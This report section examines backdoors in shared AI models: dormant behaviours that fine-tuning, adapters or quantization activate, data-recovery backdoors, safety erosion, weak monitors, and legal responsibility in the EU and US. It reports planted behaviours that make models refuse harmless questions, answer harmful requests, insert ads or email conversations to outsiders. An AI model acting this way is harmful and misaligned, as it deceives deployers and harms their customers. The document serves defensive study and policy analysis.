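### Behavior that appears after fine-tuning

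A planted behavior can also stay inactive until the deployer fine-tunes the model. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Watch Your Steps* on language models with 1 billion to 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models for 2,000 steps on each of four public datasets and then asked them roughly 1,500 general questions. One planted behavior was to mention a fast-food brand in ordinary answers.

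| Fine-tuning data | Llama answers with the brand | Phi-2 answers with the brand |
|---|---|---|
| None (the published model) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Medical questions | 48.3% | 43.8% |

Untampered models that went through the same fine-tuning mentioned the brand in at most 0.1% of answers. The attack used no trigger, and the team prepared it without the deployer's dataset. But the deployer's choice of data still affected the result. Fine-tuning on general instructions, which directly teach a model to answer questions without advertising, kept the behavior from appearing. A third planted behavior, refusing harmless questions, also conflicts with most fine-tuning data. It exceeded 10% only after training on mathematics, when it reached 25% in Llama and 22% in Phi-2.

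Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as robust to the deployer's settings, but their results vary widely with those settings. With medical data and the default settings, the Llama model averaged 43.6% over five runs. Training for 10,000 steps instead of 2,000 reduced this to 31.1%. Training an adapter instead of all the weights reduced it to 8.8%, and a learning rate five times lower reduced it to 4.8%. With programming data, the adapter figure was only 0.2%. Many deployers would therefore see little or no effect, but an attacker whose model has thousands of users needs only some of them to choose settings under which the attack works.

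Partial updates thus had opposite effects. Freezing weights preserved an active backdoor in Cui and colleagues' experiments, but here a small adapter often changed the model too little to activate a dormant behavior.

Image models gave more consistent results. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with CLIP, a widely used model that links pictures with text. Their trigger was a pattern almost invisible to a person. They prepared the attack with ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, then fine-tuned the model on five other collections and compared the result with an ordinary backdoor.

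| Deployer's images | Ordinary backdoor, before → after | Dormant backdoor, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech101) | 91.2% → 4.5% | 0.1% → 99.2% |
| Flowers | 99.5% → 20.6% | 0.1% → 99.2% |
| Food | 99.8% → 40.2% | 0.6% → 99.6% |
| Pets | 99.4% → 57.0% | 0.1% → 99.6% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 97.9% → 63.6% | 0.2% → 99.7% |

The same fine-tuning weakened one backdoor and activated the other. Clean accuracy stayed close to that of an untampered model. In a further test on the everyday objects, the fine-tuning method made little difference to the success rate, which was 96.5% after updating all the weights and at least 94% with each of four lighter methods.

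Li, Wang and colleagues say that the attacker needs no knowledge of the deployer's task. They do assume that the deployer uses standard training methods and that the model represents a concept such as "dog" similarly across datasets. They targeted the first category in each dataset. A real attacker would presumably still have to guess a category that the deployer's task includes, which is easier for common objects than for a company's private categories.

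*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that the attacker anticipates the kind of task and collects a small set of similar images, though not the deployer's own. Jin and colleagues report that earlier attacks of this type often failed, with success rates dropping to 1–3%, when fine-tuning changed the whole model and the deployer's task differed substantially from the model's original training. Their own attack reached success rates of up to 97%, but they do not claim that it carries over to unrelated tasks.

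They also show how much an attack success rate can mislead if it includes inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class, which Tian and colleagues left out. In one of Jin and colleagues' tasks, the model decided whether tissue samples contained a tumor, and the attack aimed for "no tumor", the true answer for many samples. A stricter measure, for a target answer t, counts only changed answers:

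flip rate = (inputs with a different true answer that go from a non-t answer to t) / (inputs with a different true answer).

One earlier attack scored 57% with every sample included but only 1.9% on this measure, while Jin and colleagues' attack scored 92% and 72%. This stricter measure is the better guide whenever a task has few possible answers.

Detectors that examine the published model do poorly against all of these attacks because they mostly look for a backdoor that already works. Li, Wang and colleagues ran seven detectors, and none flagged their model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports similar results for another attack, BadBone. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the six poisoned models, although MNTD caught a larger network that Neural Cleanse had missed. Jin and colleagues found one specialized detector that recognized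 their attack and repaired the model, but only for CLIP models.

### Fine-tuning data that an attacker can recover

A corrupted model can expose the deployer's fine-tuning data as well as behave harmfully. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that an attacker who tampers with a model's weights before publishing it can later reconstruct individual examples from that data. The method worked on several kinds of model, including transformers, the design used in today's language models. For the customer-service company, those examples would be its customers' past conversations.

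Testing the published model's answers cannot show whether fine-tuning will leave customer records recoverable from its weights, because the company's data is not in the model yet. Even after fine-tuning, the model can answer every question correctly while its weights hold those records in recoverable form.

One safeguard is differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the result. In its simplest version, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 3,000 when ε = 8. Developers often accept a large ε because known attacks on untampered models achieve far less than the limit allows. Feng and Tramèr found that a corrupted model lets an attacker get close to the limit, so they consider a large ε insecure when the deployer doesn't trust the model's source.

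Gloaguen and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the attacker compromises the model, then recovers the training data by gaining access to the user's fine-tuned version. A company that publishes its fine-tuned weights gives everyone that access. Customers who can only talk to an assistant have narrower access, but some attacks may still be able to use it. In either case, removing names, addresses and card numbers from the conversations before training would limit the damage, even if the attack goes undetected.

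### Safeguards that erode without an attacker

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken a language model's safeguards even when the training data was harmless. In a second experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, the planted behavior was to answer harmful requests. They also fine-tuned untampered Llama models in the same way to account for the effect Qi had found, which gives a more recent measurement of how much fine-tuning alone weakens safeguards. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered.

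| Fine-tuning data | Untampered, 1 billion weights | Attacked, 1 billion | Untampered, 3 billion | Attacked, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 14.2% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 10.6% | 51.5% | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 32.6% | 82.8% | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 19.8% | 93.0% | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 8.8% | 73.6% | 22.5% | 92.1% |

The larger untampered model started out safer, but fine-tuning reduced its safety more. After fine-tuning on programming examples, it answered nearly ten times as many harmful requests as before. The smaller model became slightly safer after fine-tuning on two of the four datasets. Fine-tuning therefore often makes a model less safe, but not always, and the size of the effect depends on both the model and the data. These models are small and had all their weights updated, so the exact percentages may not carry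 over to the company's 8-billion-parameter model.

A likely reason is that examples of solved programming problems contain requests and helpful answers but few refusals, so training on them does little to reward the model for continuing to refuse. Customer-service conversations are probably similar, since staff spend most of their time helping people.

Ordinary erosion can also hide an attack. If the company finds that its fine-tuned model answers 40% of harmful requests, the table supports two explanations. The model may be an unattacked one fine-tuned on programming data, or an attacked one fine-tuned with settings that only partly activated the behavior. Testing the published models for harmful answers would not have shown which explanation was right, because the attacked ones answered about the same share of harmful requests as the others. Some attacked models did lose general ability.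 The one with 3 billion weights scored 56.4 on a mathematics test, against 68.5 for the original.

### Adapters from other publishers

A deployer may skip fine-tuning and download somebody else's adapter. The usual kind, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W in the base model:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the number in W. This is why adapters are small and easy to share.

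The base model and the adapter often come from different publishers, and a test of either one does not cover the pair. A test of the base uses W without BA. The adapter cannot run by itself, so its publisher can only test it on a particular base, and the deployer may load it on another. Suppose two base models follow the toy refund model's rule, which sends a request to staff when its total is above zero. For one request, the total is 0.3 in the first base and 0.1 in the second, so both send it to staff. An adapter that subtracts 0.2 from the total leaves the first decision unchanged but makes the second base approve the refund.

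Ten base models and 100 compatible adapters would take 110 tests to check individually, but they form 1,000 pairs. With 3,000 prompts per pair and two seconds per reply, testing every pair would take about 69 days on one graphics card. If deployers load two adapters at once, the number of combinations rises to 10 × 4,950, or 49,500. A repository could realistically test only the most popular combinations.

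An adapter is large enough to carry a backdoor. Wen and colleagues planted their length trigger in a Gemma model by training adapters of three sizes, and the attack success rate was 100% for each. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by less than two percentage points. Lin and colleagues' 100-character key also fitted in an adapter. A trusted base model therefore gives little assurance about the base and adapter together. Even a test on the right base can miss a problem if the precision differs, as with the disguised adapter that misbehaved only on a quantized base. None of these experiments measured how often harmless adapters and bases combine badly by accident.

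### Checks after fine-tuning

The most direct check is to send both the published and fine-tuned models the same harmful requests and compare their refusals, as in the paired tests for compression. This doesn't require knowing whether an attacker is involved, and a large drop in refusals is a problem either way.

Finding the cause takes a further comparison. If the downloaded model is a modified copy of a well-known one, the deployer can fine-tune the trusted original on the same data with the same settings. Write S for the suspect model's rate of answering harmful requests and C for the trusted one's. The change that ordinary fine-tuning does not explain is

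(S_after − S_before) − (C_after − C_before).

For the Llama models with 3 billion weights trained on programming data, this difference is (89.9 − 3.1) − (42.7 − 4.4), or 48.5 percentage points. The comparison doubles the amount of training and requires a version of the model that the deployer has reason to trust.

Deployers should also test a fine-tuned model on questions outside its new task. Gloaguen and colleagues warn that a user who tests only the task may miss an advertisement that appears in general answers. The behaviors they planted emerged within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, so an early check could let a deployer stop before finishing the run. They also suggest that quantizing a published model or adding noise to its weights may bring out such a behavior before any fine-tuning. A repository could run these tests once for all its users.

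Input length is another thing to vary. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, the backdoor made the model try to email the conversation to an outsider once it grew long enough. This succeeded in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and 75% of those over 700. An ordinary customer could trigger the backdoor by continuing to talk. A test with only single short questions would almost certainly miss it, but a few dozen long conversations would probably reveal it.

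The evidence for automatic monitors is weaker. Boisvert and colleagues tested one that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It caught every triggered task but flagged 97% of harmless tasks in one setting and 100% in the other, because the examples that defined "normal" didn't match the agent's real work. Cui and colleagues tested a different monitor, which caught 99% of triggered inputs and flagged 10% of clean ones, a rate that would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day at 10,000 conversations a day.

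For the customer-service assistant, the company could start with 300 harmful requests. Suppose the published model answers 12 of them (4%) and the fine-tuned model answers 90 (30%). The company then fine-tunes the trusted original on the same conversations, and its count rises from 12 to 84 (28%). The two fine-tuned models differ by only six requests, or two percentage points, which could easily be chance, so ordinary erosion is the likely cause of the increase.

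The company could add examples of correct refusals to its training data and fine-tune again. The film-review experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, since mixing in old examples preserved an old skill, although it also preserved the backdoor. The company would then repeat the 300 requests, along with general questions and long conversations, on the 4-bit version that customers will use.

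It would need to repeat this each time it retrains the assistant on new conversations. In one of Cui and colleagues' Qwen models, the first round of clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 4%, but the next round raised it to 17%.

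## How responsibility is divided in practice, contract and law

The customer-service company should run many tests on its assistant and repeat most of them whenever it retrains, but evidence from public code suggests that many deployers check very little. The contracts they accept leave them with most of the risk. EU law puts some duties on trainers and more on companies that sell finished products. US federal agencies mainly offer advice, and very little in the contracts or the law binds the tester.

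### How deployers choose and check models

In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners about how they chose models on Hugging Face. The practitioners described missing information, models that did not perform as their publishers claimed, and risks in the models themselves. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these problems are. The team also examined the site and found a lack of signatures.

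A much larger study, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), looked at code instead. It searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. It found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one project, and 21,313 mentions across 5,040 code repositories. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face.

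To see whether developers took precautions, Nguyen and colleagues analyzed 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 of these projects. They turned each file into a graph that traces the model's name from where it appears to the function that uses it, then searched the graphs for recurring patterns. None of the 195 patterns left after removing redundant ones included a check of the model's provenance or a step to make the files safe. In many files, the developer passed the name straight to a loading function. Some also allowed the repository to run its own code.

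Protect AI flags any ability to run code, so many of the flagged models may be harmless, and the 5,040 projects are not necessarily compromised. The model with the most mentions is a tiny test model that Hugging Face published for its own use. The search kept only the most frequent patterns for each software library, so it would miss a check that only a handful of developers wrote. If a company scans a model and copies it to internal storage, its loading code would not show this. Some developers may have chosen a model before Protect AI flagged it.

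The study does show how easily developers can miss a warning. One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. Nguyen and colleagues found it in 449 code repositories and 82 hosted applications, and 24 other models were fine-tuned versions of it. Only four of the 24 had moved to the safetensors format, and most had no scan result. A developer who picked one of these versions would not have seen the warning on the original's page.

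Deployers may also expect too much of the available protections. Digregorio and colleagues found that most frameworks and repositories address security risks only partly, often by leaving them to the user. In a survey for the same study, users tended to trust settings that developers advertised as secure.

### What the contracts promise

Suppose an attacker uses a backdoor in the company's assistant to obtain $20,000 in refunds. The company could try to recover the money from the repository, the trainer or the tester, but under standard terms it is unlikely to succeed with any of them.

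Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), downloading another user's model is "at your own risk". Hugging Face provides its services "as is" and excludes liability for indirect losses, including lost profits and data. For anything else, it caps its liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, or $50 for a free service. The cap does not apply to fraud, gross negligence, recklessness or willful misconduct. Users also agree to cover Hugging Face's costs if somebody sues it over their use of the service.

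Hugging Face has since revised the terms. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such documents, dates a newer version to 5 May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, Hugging Face still excludes liability for lost data, lost profits and indirect harm.

The terms make uploaders responsible for their own content, which must not be misleading or unlawful. That might help against a trainer who planted a backdoor, if the company could find the person behind the account. The model's license would usually protect an honest trainer whose model turned out to have a flaw. Many open-weight models use the Apache License 2.0, which gives no warranty and leaves users to decide whether the model suits their purpose. Anyone who redistributes a modified copy must mark the files they changed, but need not test them. The license does allow a redistributor to sell a warranty in its own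 name, so a deployer can pay somebody else to carry the risk.

Testers disclaim responsibility too. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, has run a public database that gives models a "Risk Overview" based on their robustness, security, fairness and any vulnerability reports from users. Under MITRE's *Terms of Service*, these overviews are for information only, do not endorse any model and come without a warranty, so a deployer who relies on one has no promise that it is right. The disclaimer is reasonable for a free service, since a tester facing unlimited claims over millions of models would probably stop publishing results.

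### Who pays the tester

The companies that scan Hugging Face's public models also sell security products to businesses. Deployers see the public results for free, and the companies get publicity and see new attacks early. The companies therefore have good reason to find and announce malicious models, but less reason to measure what they miss, because a miss usually becomes public only if someone else finds it.

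Other people bear the consequences of a scanner's mistakes. A publisher loses users if the scanner wrongly flags its model, and the deployer suffers the damage if the scanner passes a malicious one. Competition between scanning companies helps a little, since a rival can embarrass a company by catching what it missed, but not when none of them has a test for a threat, as with backdoors in the weights.

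The wording of a badge can lead users to think a scan covered more than it did. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a government regulator, tells users that Protect AI scans models for malicious code and that they can see "safety results" before downloading. Some readers may take these results as a verdict on the whole model, though they cover only malicious code. A label such as "JFrog Certified" suggests even more, because in many industries a certificate means that an accredited body checked a product against a published standard and can withdraw the certificate if the product changes. A scanner's badge means only that one company's software found no problem it recognized in one version of the files. The badge would be more useful if it listed the version, the date and the threats covered.

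### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. The year before, Hugging Face had reportedly refused a $500 million investment from NVIDIA because its founders wanted to stay independent (Fortune, 2026). The investment would have made NVIDIA the largest minority shareholder.

NVIDIA promises that Hugging Face will remain open to every model builder and that users will not need NVIDIA's hardware. Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* quotes a company vice president who argues that NVIDIA has a commercial reason to keep this promise, because developers will stay only if they trust the site. Michael Monaghan, an investor quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), likewise thinks that supporting everyone's hardware would preserve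 the site's neutrality and keep its developers. The deal may also benefit security directly. Tests that would catch a dormant backdoor cost far more than a file scan, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company can help improve safety and model evaluation on the site.

Techzine reports that several observers doubted whether Hugging Face could stay neutral under NVIDIA, the dominant supplier of AI hardware. It puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, so NVIDIA presumably expects to gain something beyond the site's current income. Axios suggests that NVIDIA might steer developers toward its own products.

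For testing, NVIDIA's more direct conflict of interest is that it also trains models. It has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face and describes itself as the site's largest contributor of open models and data. Once it owns the site, it will control the pages that display warnings about its own and its competitors' models. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA plans to abuse this position, but its promises about hardware and openness do not settle how the site will treat a disputed warning on an NVIDIA model. Separate companies already run several of the scanners, which gives some protection. Publishing the raw results from those scanners, along with a record of any warning that Hugging Face removes, would strengthen that protection.

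### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act places most of its duties for shared models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is still the provider, so Hugging Face is not the provider of models that others upload. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will use their interpretation when it enforces the Act.

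As a rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what the provider of such a model has to do:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products
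- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

The documentation that model providers supply to other companies would help a deployer most. It covers the model's intended tasks, its design, what it needs to run, and the type and origin of its training data. But most providers of free, open-source models don't have to supply it, document the model for the authorities, or appoint a representative.

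To qualify for the exemption, a provider must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. The European Commission would not accept a research-only license, or one that requires separate permission above a certain number of monthly users. The exemption is based on the view that an openly published model is already transparent, which is only partly true for security because a deployer can read every weight and still not find a backdoor.

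The EU AI Act requires providers to test for dangerous behavior only if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. These providers must carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other attacks, even if they release it as open source. The Act places no comparable duties on independent testers.

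The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to the guidelines and Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), it can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. So far, attention has gone to the largest developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

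The Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning products built on models. The customer-service company would normally be the provider of its own assistant, even though it only downloaded the underlying model. Its main duty would be to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. A company that used the same model to rank job applicants would have a high-risk system and many more duties. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

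Article 15 of the Act comes closest to addressing supply-chain risk. It requires companies that build high-risk systems to give them suitable protection against attacks, including tampering with pretrained components. This requirement does not cover an ordinary customer-service assistant.

### When a modified model has a new provider

A deployer who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission expects this to happen only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It usually assumes such a change if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

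For many language models, a standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 · P · D,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in training. Suppose the company's model has 8 billion weights and the trainer used 15 trillion tokens. Training then took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. This makes it a general-purpose model, but leaves it well below the threshold for systemic risk. A third of the total is 2.4 × 10²³.

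The company fine-tunes the model on 20,000 conversations of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 30 million tokens. By the same formula, this takes 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. To quantize the model, the company runs 128 sample texts of 2,048 tokens each through the weights. This takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, because running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, while training takes six.

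| Step | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the original training | 2.4 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens, for comparison | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.02% |
| The company's fine-tuning | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0006% |
| Calibration for 4-bit quantization | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 0.000002% |

The company would have to do about 167,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach the threshold. Quantization arguably doesn't count toward it, because for a model of this size the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights.

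If the company does not know how much compute the trainer used and can't estimate it, it can use a third of 10²³ FLOP as the threshold instead. Its fine-tuning would still be about 23,000 times too small to make it a provider. The European Commission says that most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider. Even a company that passed the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

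The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether an earlier security test still applies. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, 4-bit quantization nearly always activated the hidden behavior, yet every one of those conversions would fall far below the Commission's compute threshold for treating the modifier as a provider. The Commission designed the threshold to identify changes large enough to justify new paperwork without burdening everyone who adapts a model, not to show when security tests need repeating. A threshold low enough to cover quantization would turn thousands of hobbyists into providers. Under the current threshold, however, a deployer can activate a backdoor without acquiring any duty under these rules to look for it.

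### Product security and liability in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also puts pressure on the company that sells the final product. It covers hardware and software that companies place on the EU market. Manufacturers must check that components from other suppliers, including free open-source ones, do not compromise the product's security. This duty would apply to a model inside a phone app. It is less clear whether a weight file on its own counts as software, because the law defines software as computer code.

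Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting in their products, and to send a first warning within 24 hours. Most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027. People who publish free software outside any commercial activity are exempt. The customer-service company may also fall outside the law if it runs the assistant on its own servers and does not sell it as a product.

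The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. A manufacturer that builds a faulty open-source model into its product can be liable for the result, while the volunteer who published the model for free is not. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also become liable as its manufacturer. Whether a modification is substantial depends on its effect on safety, not on the compute used, so a small amount of fine-tuning could in principle be enough.

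Companies cannot use contract terms to avoid this liability to an injured person. But the directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. It would help someone hurt by a car that misread a stop sign, but it would not help the customer-service company recover its $20,000.

Neither law makes an independent tester responsible for a wrong result merely because a deployer relied on it. The deployer would need a claim under its contract with the tester or under national law, and most users of free scan results have not paid for anything.

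### Guidance and bills in the United States

US federal guidance is more demanding of deployers than the AI Act, but it is voluntary. In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published SP 800-218A, a guide to secure AI development. The guide advises organizations to verify the integrity and provenance of any model they acquire, and to scan and test it before use. It is written for companies that produce models, build systems from them, or buy those systems.

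In *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, also from 2024, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and several partner agencies advise organizations to inspect imported models in an isolated environment before running them on company systems. They also recommend testing a model again after modifying it, a step the EU's compute threshold does not require. A small company may find this advice hard to follow, since it tells deployers what to achieve but cannot give them a reliable backdoor detector.

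Two California bills from 2025 dealt with testers more directly. One of them, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enroll with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct. The bill could cover small auditing firms as well as large ones, but it was written for formal audits. An automatic scan of a stranger's upload involves no client and no audit report, so it fits the scheme poorly.

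SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organizations to certify AI models and developers. A certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. The bill would have set standards for the certifying organizations, but certification would be voluntary, and few people who share a model for free would have a reason to seek it. Certification would also need an expiry rule, or a developer might keep its legal protection after changing the model.

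### Proposals for closing the gap

Nguyen and colleagues recommend safer default settings in the software that loads models, and protections at the point where a developer builds a model into an application. A legislator could go further and make repositories responsible for some of the protection, for example by requiring them to scan every upload before releasing it, label incomplete scans clearly, and block flagged files unless the deployer deliberately overrides the warning.

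Open-source developers have good reason to worry about false alarms. At the error rates in the earlier example, a scanner would flag more than 63,000 harmless models in every million, and many of their publishers are volunteers with no time to appeal. Smaller repositories might also close, which would leave deployers more dependent on Hugging Face. A duty that applied only to models with more than, say, 1,000 downloads a month would be cheaper. But deployers often encounter malicious models in the first few days after upload, before genuine downloads would pass that limit, and attackers can inflate download counts, as the imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter showed.

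Another proposal is to accredit testers. After the TrojAI program, Reese and colleagues recommended a dedicated team or certification body. The program also offers a model for accreditation. An independent body would keep a secret collection of clean and tampered models, run each tester's tools on it, and publish how many backdoors the tools found, how many false alarms they raised and how often they gave no verdict. The European Commission has acknowledged that outside evaluators may use inconsistent methods, and says it may work toward a common approach. But accreditation fees could drive out free scanners, and any fixed collection would soon favor tools tuned to old attacks, so the body would have to keep adding models with new attacks.

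Requiring a new test after each modification would deal most directly with backdoors that compression or fine-tuning activates. A small deployer could probably afford the few hours of computing, but the staff time would cost more, and a company that retrained every month would have to pay for it each time.

Starting with intermediaries would be more efficient, because many deployers share their quantized copies. Even then, a volunteer who converts models might stop publishing them rather than accept a legal duty. A lighter rule could require publishers only to state which tests they ran on the modified files, and allow them to answer "none". Deployers would then know whether the publisher had tested the modified files or they had only the original's test result, though the rule would not make the model safer.

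Shared incident reports would help deployers learn from one another. The AI Act requires incident reports from providers of models with systemic risk and of high-risk AI systems, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers products, so there may be no obvious place to report an incident involving a small model on Hugging Face. MITRE's database accepted vulnerability reports from users, but reporting was voluntary.

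Deployers might hesitate to report an attack that exposed customer data or invited a lawsuit. A volunteer trainer could lose their reputation over a false report, and an early public warning might help other attackers before deployers replace the model. A confidential first report would reduce these risks. Once an investigator confirmed the problem, the database could publish the hash of the affected files and the adaptation that brought out the behavior. Other deployers could then look for the same files without learning which company had been attacked.
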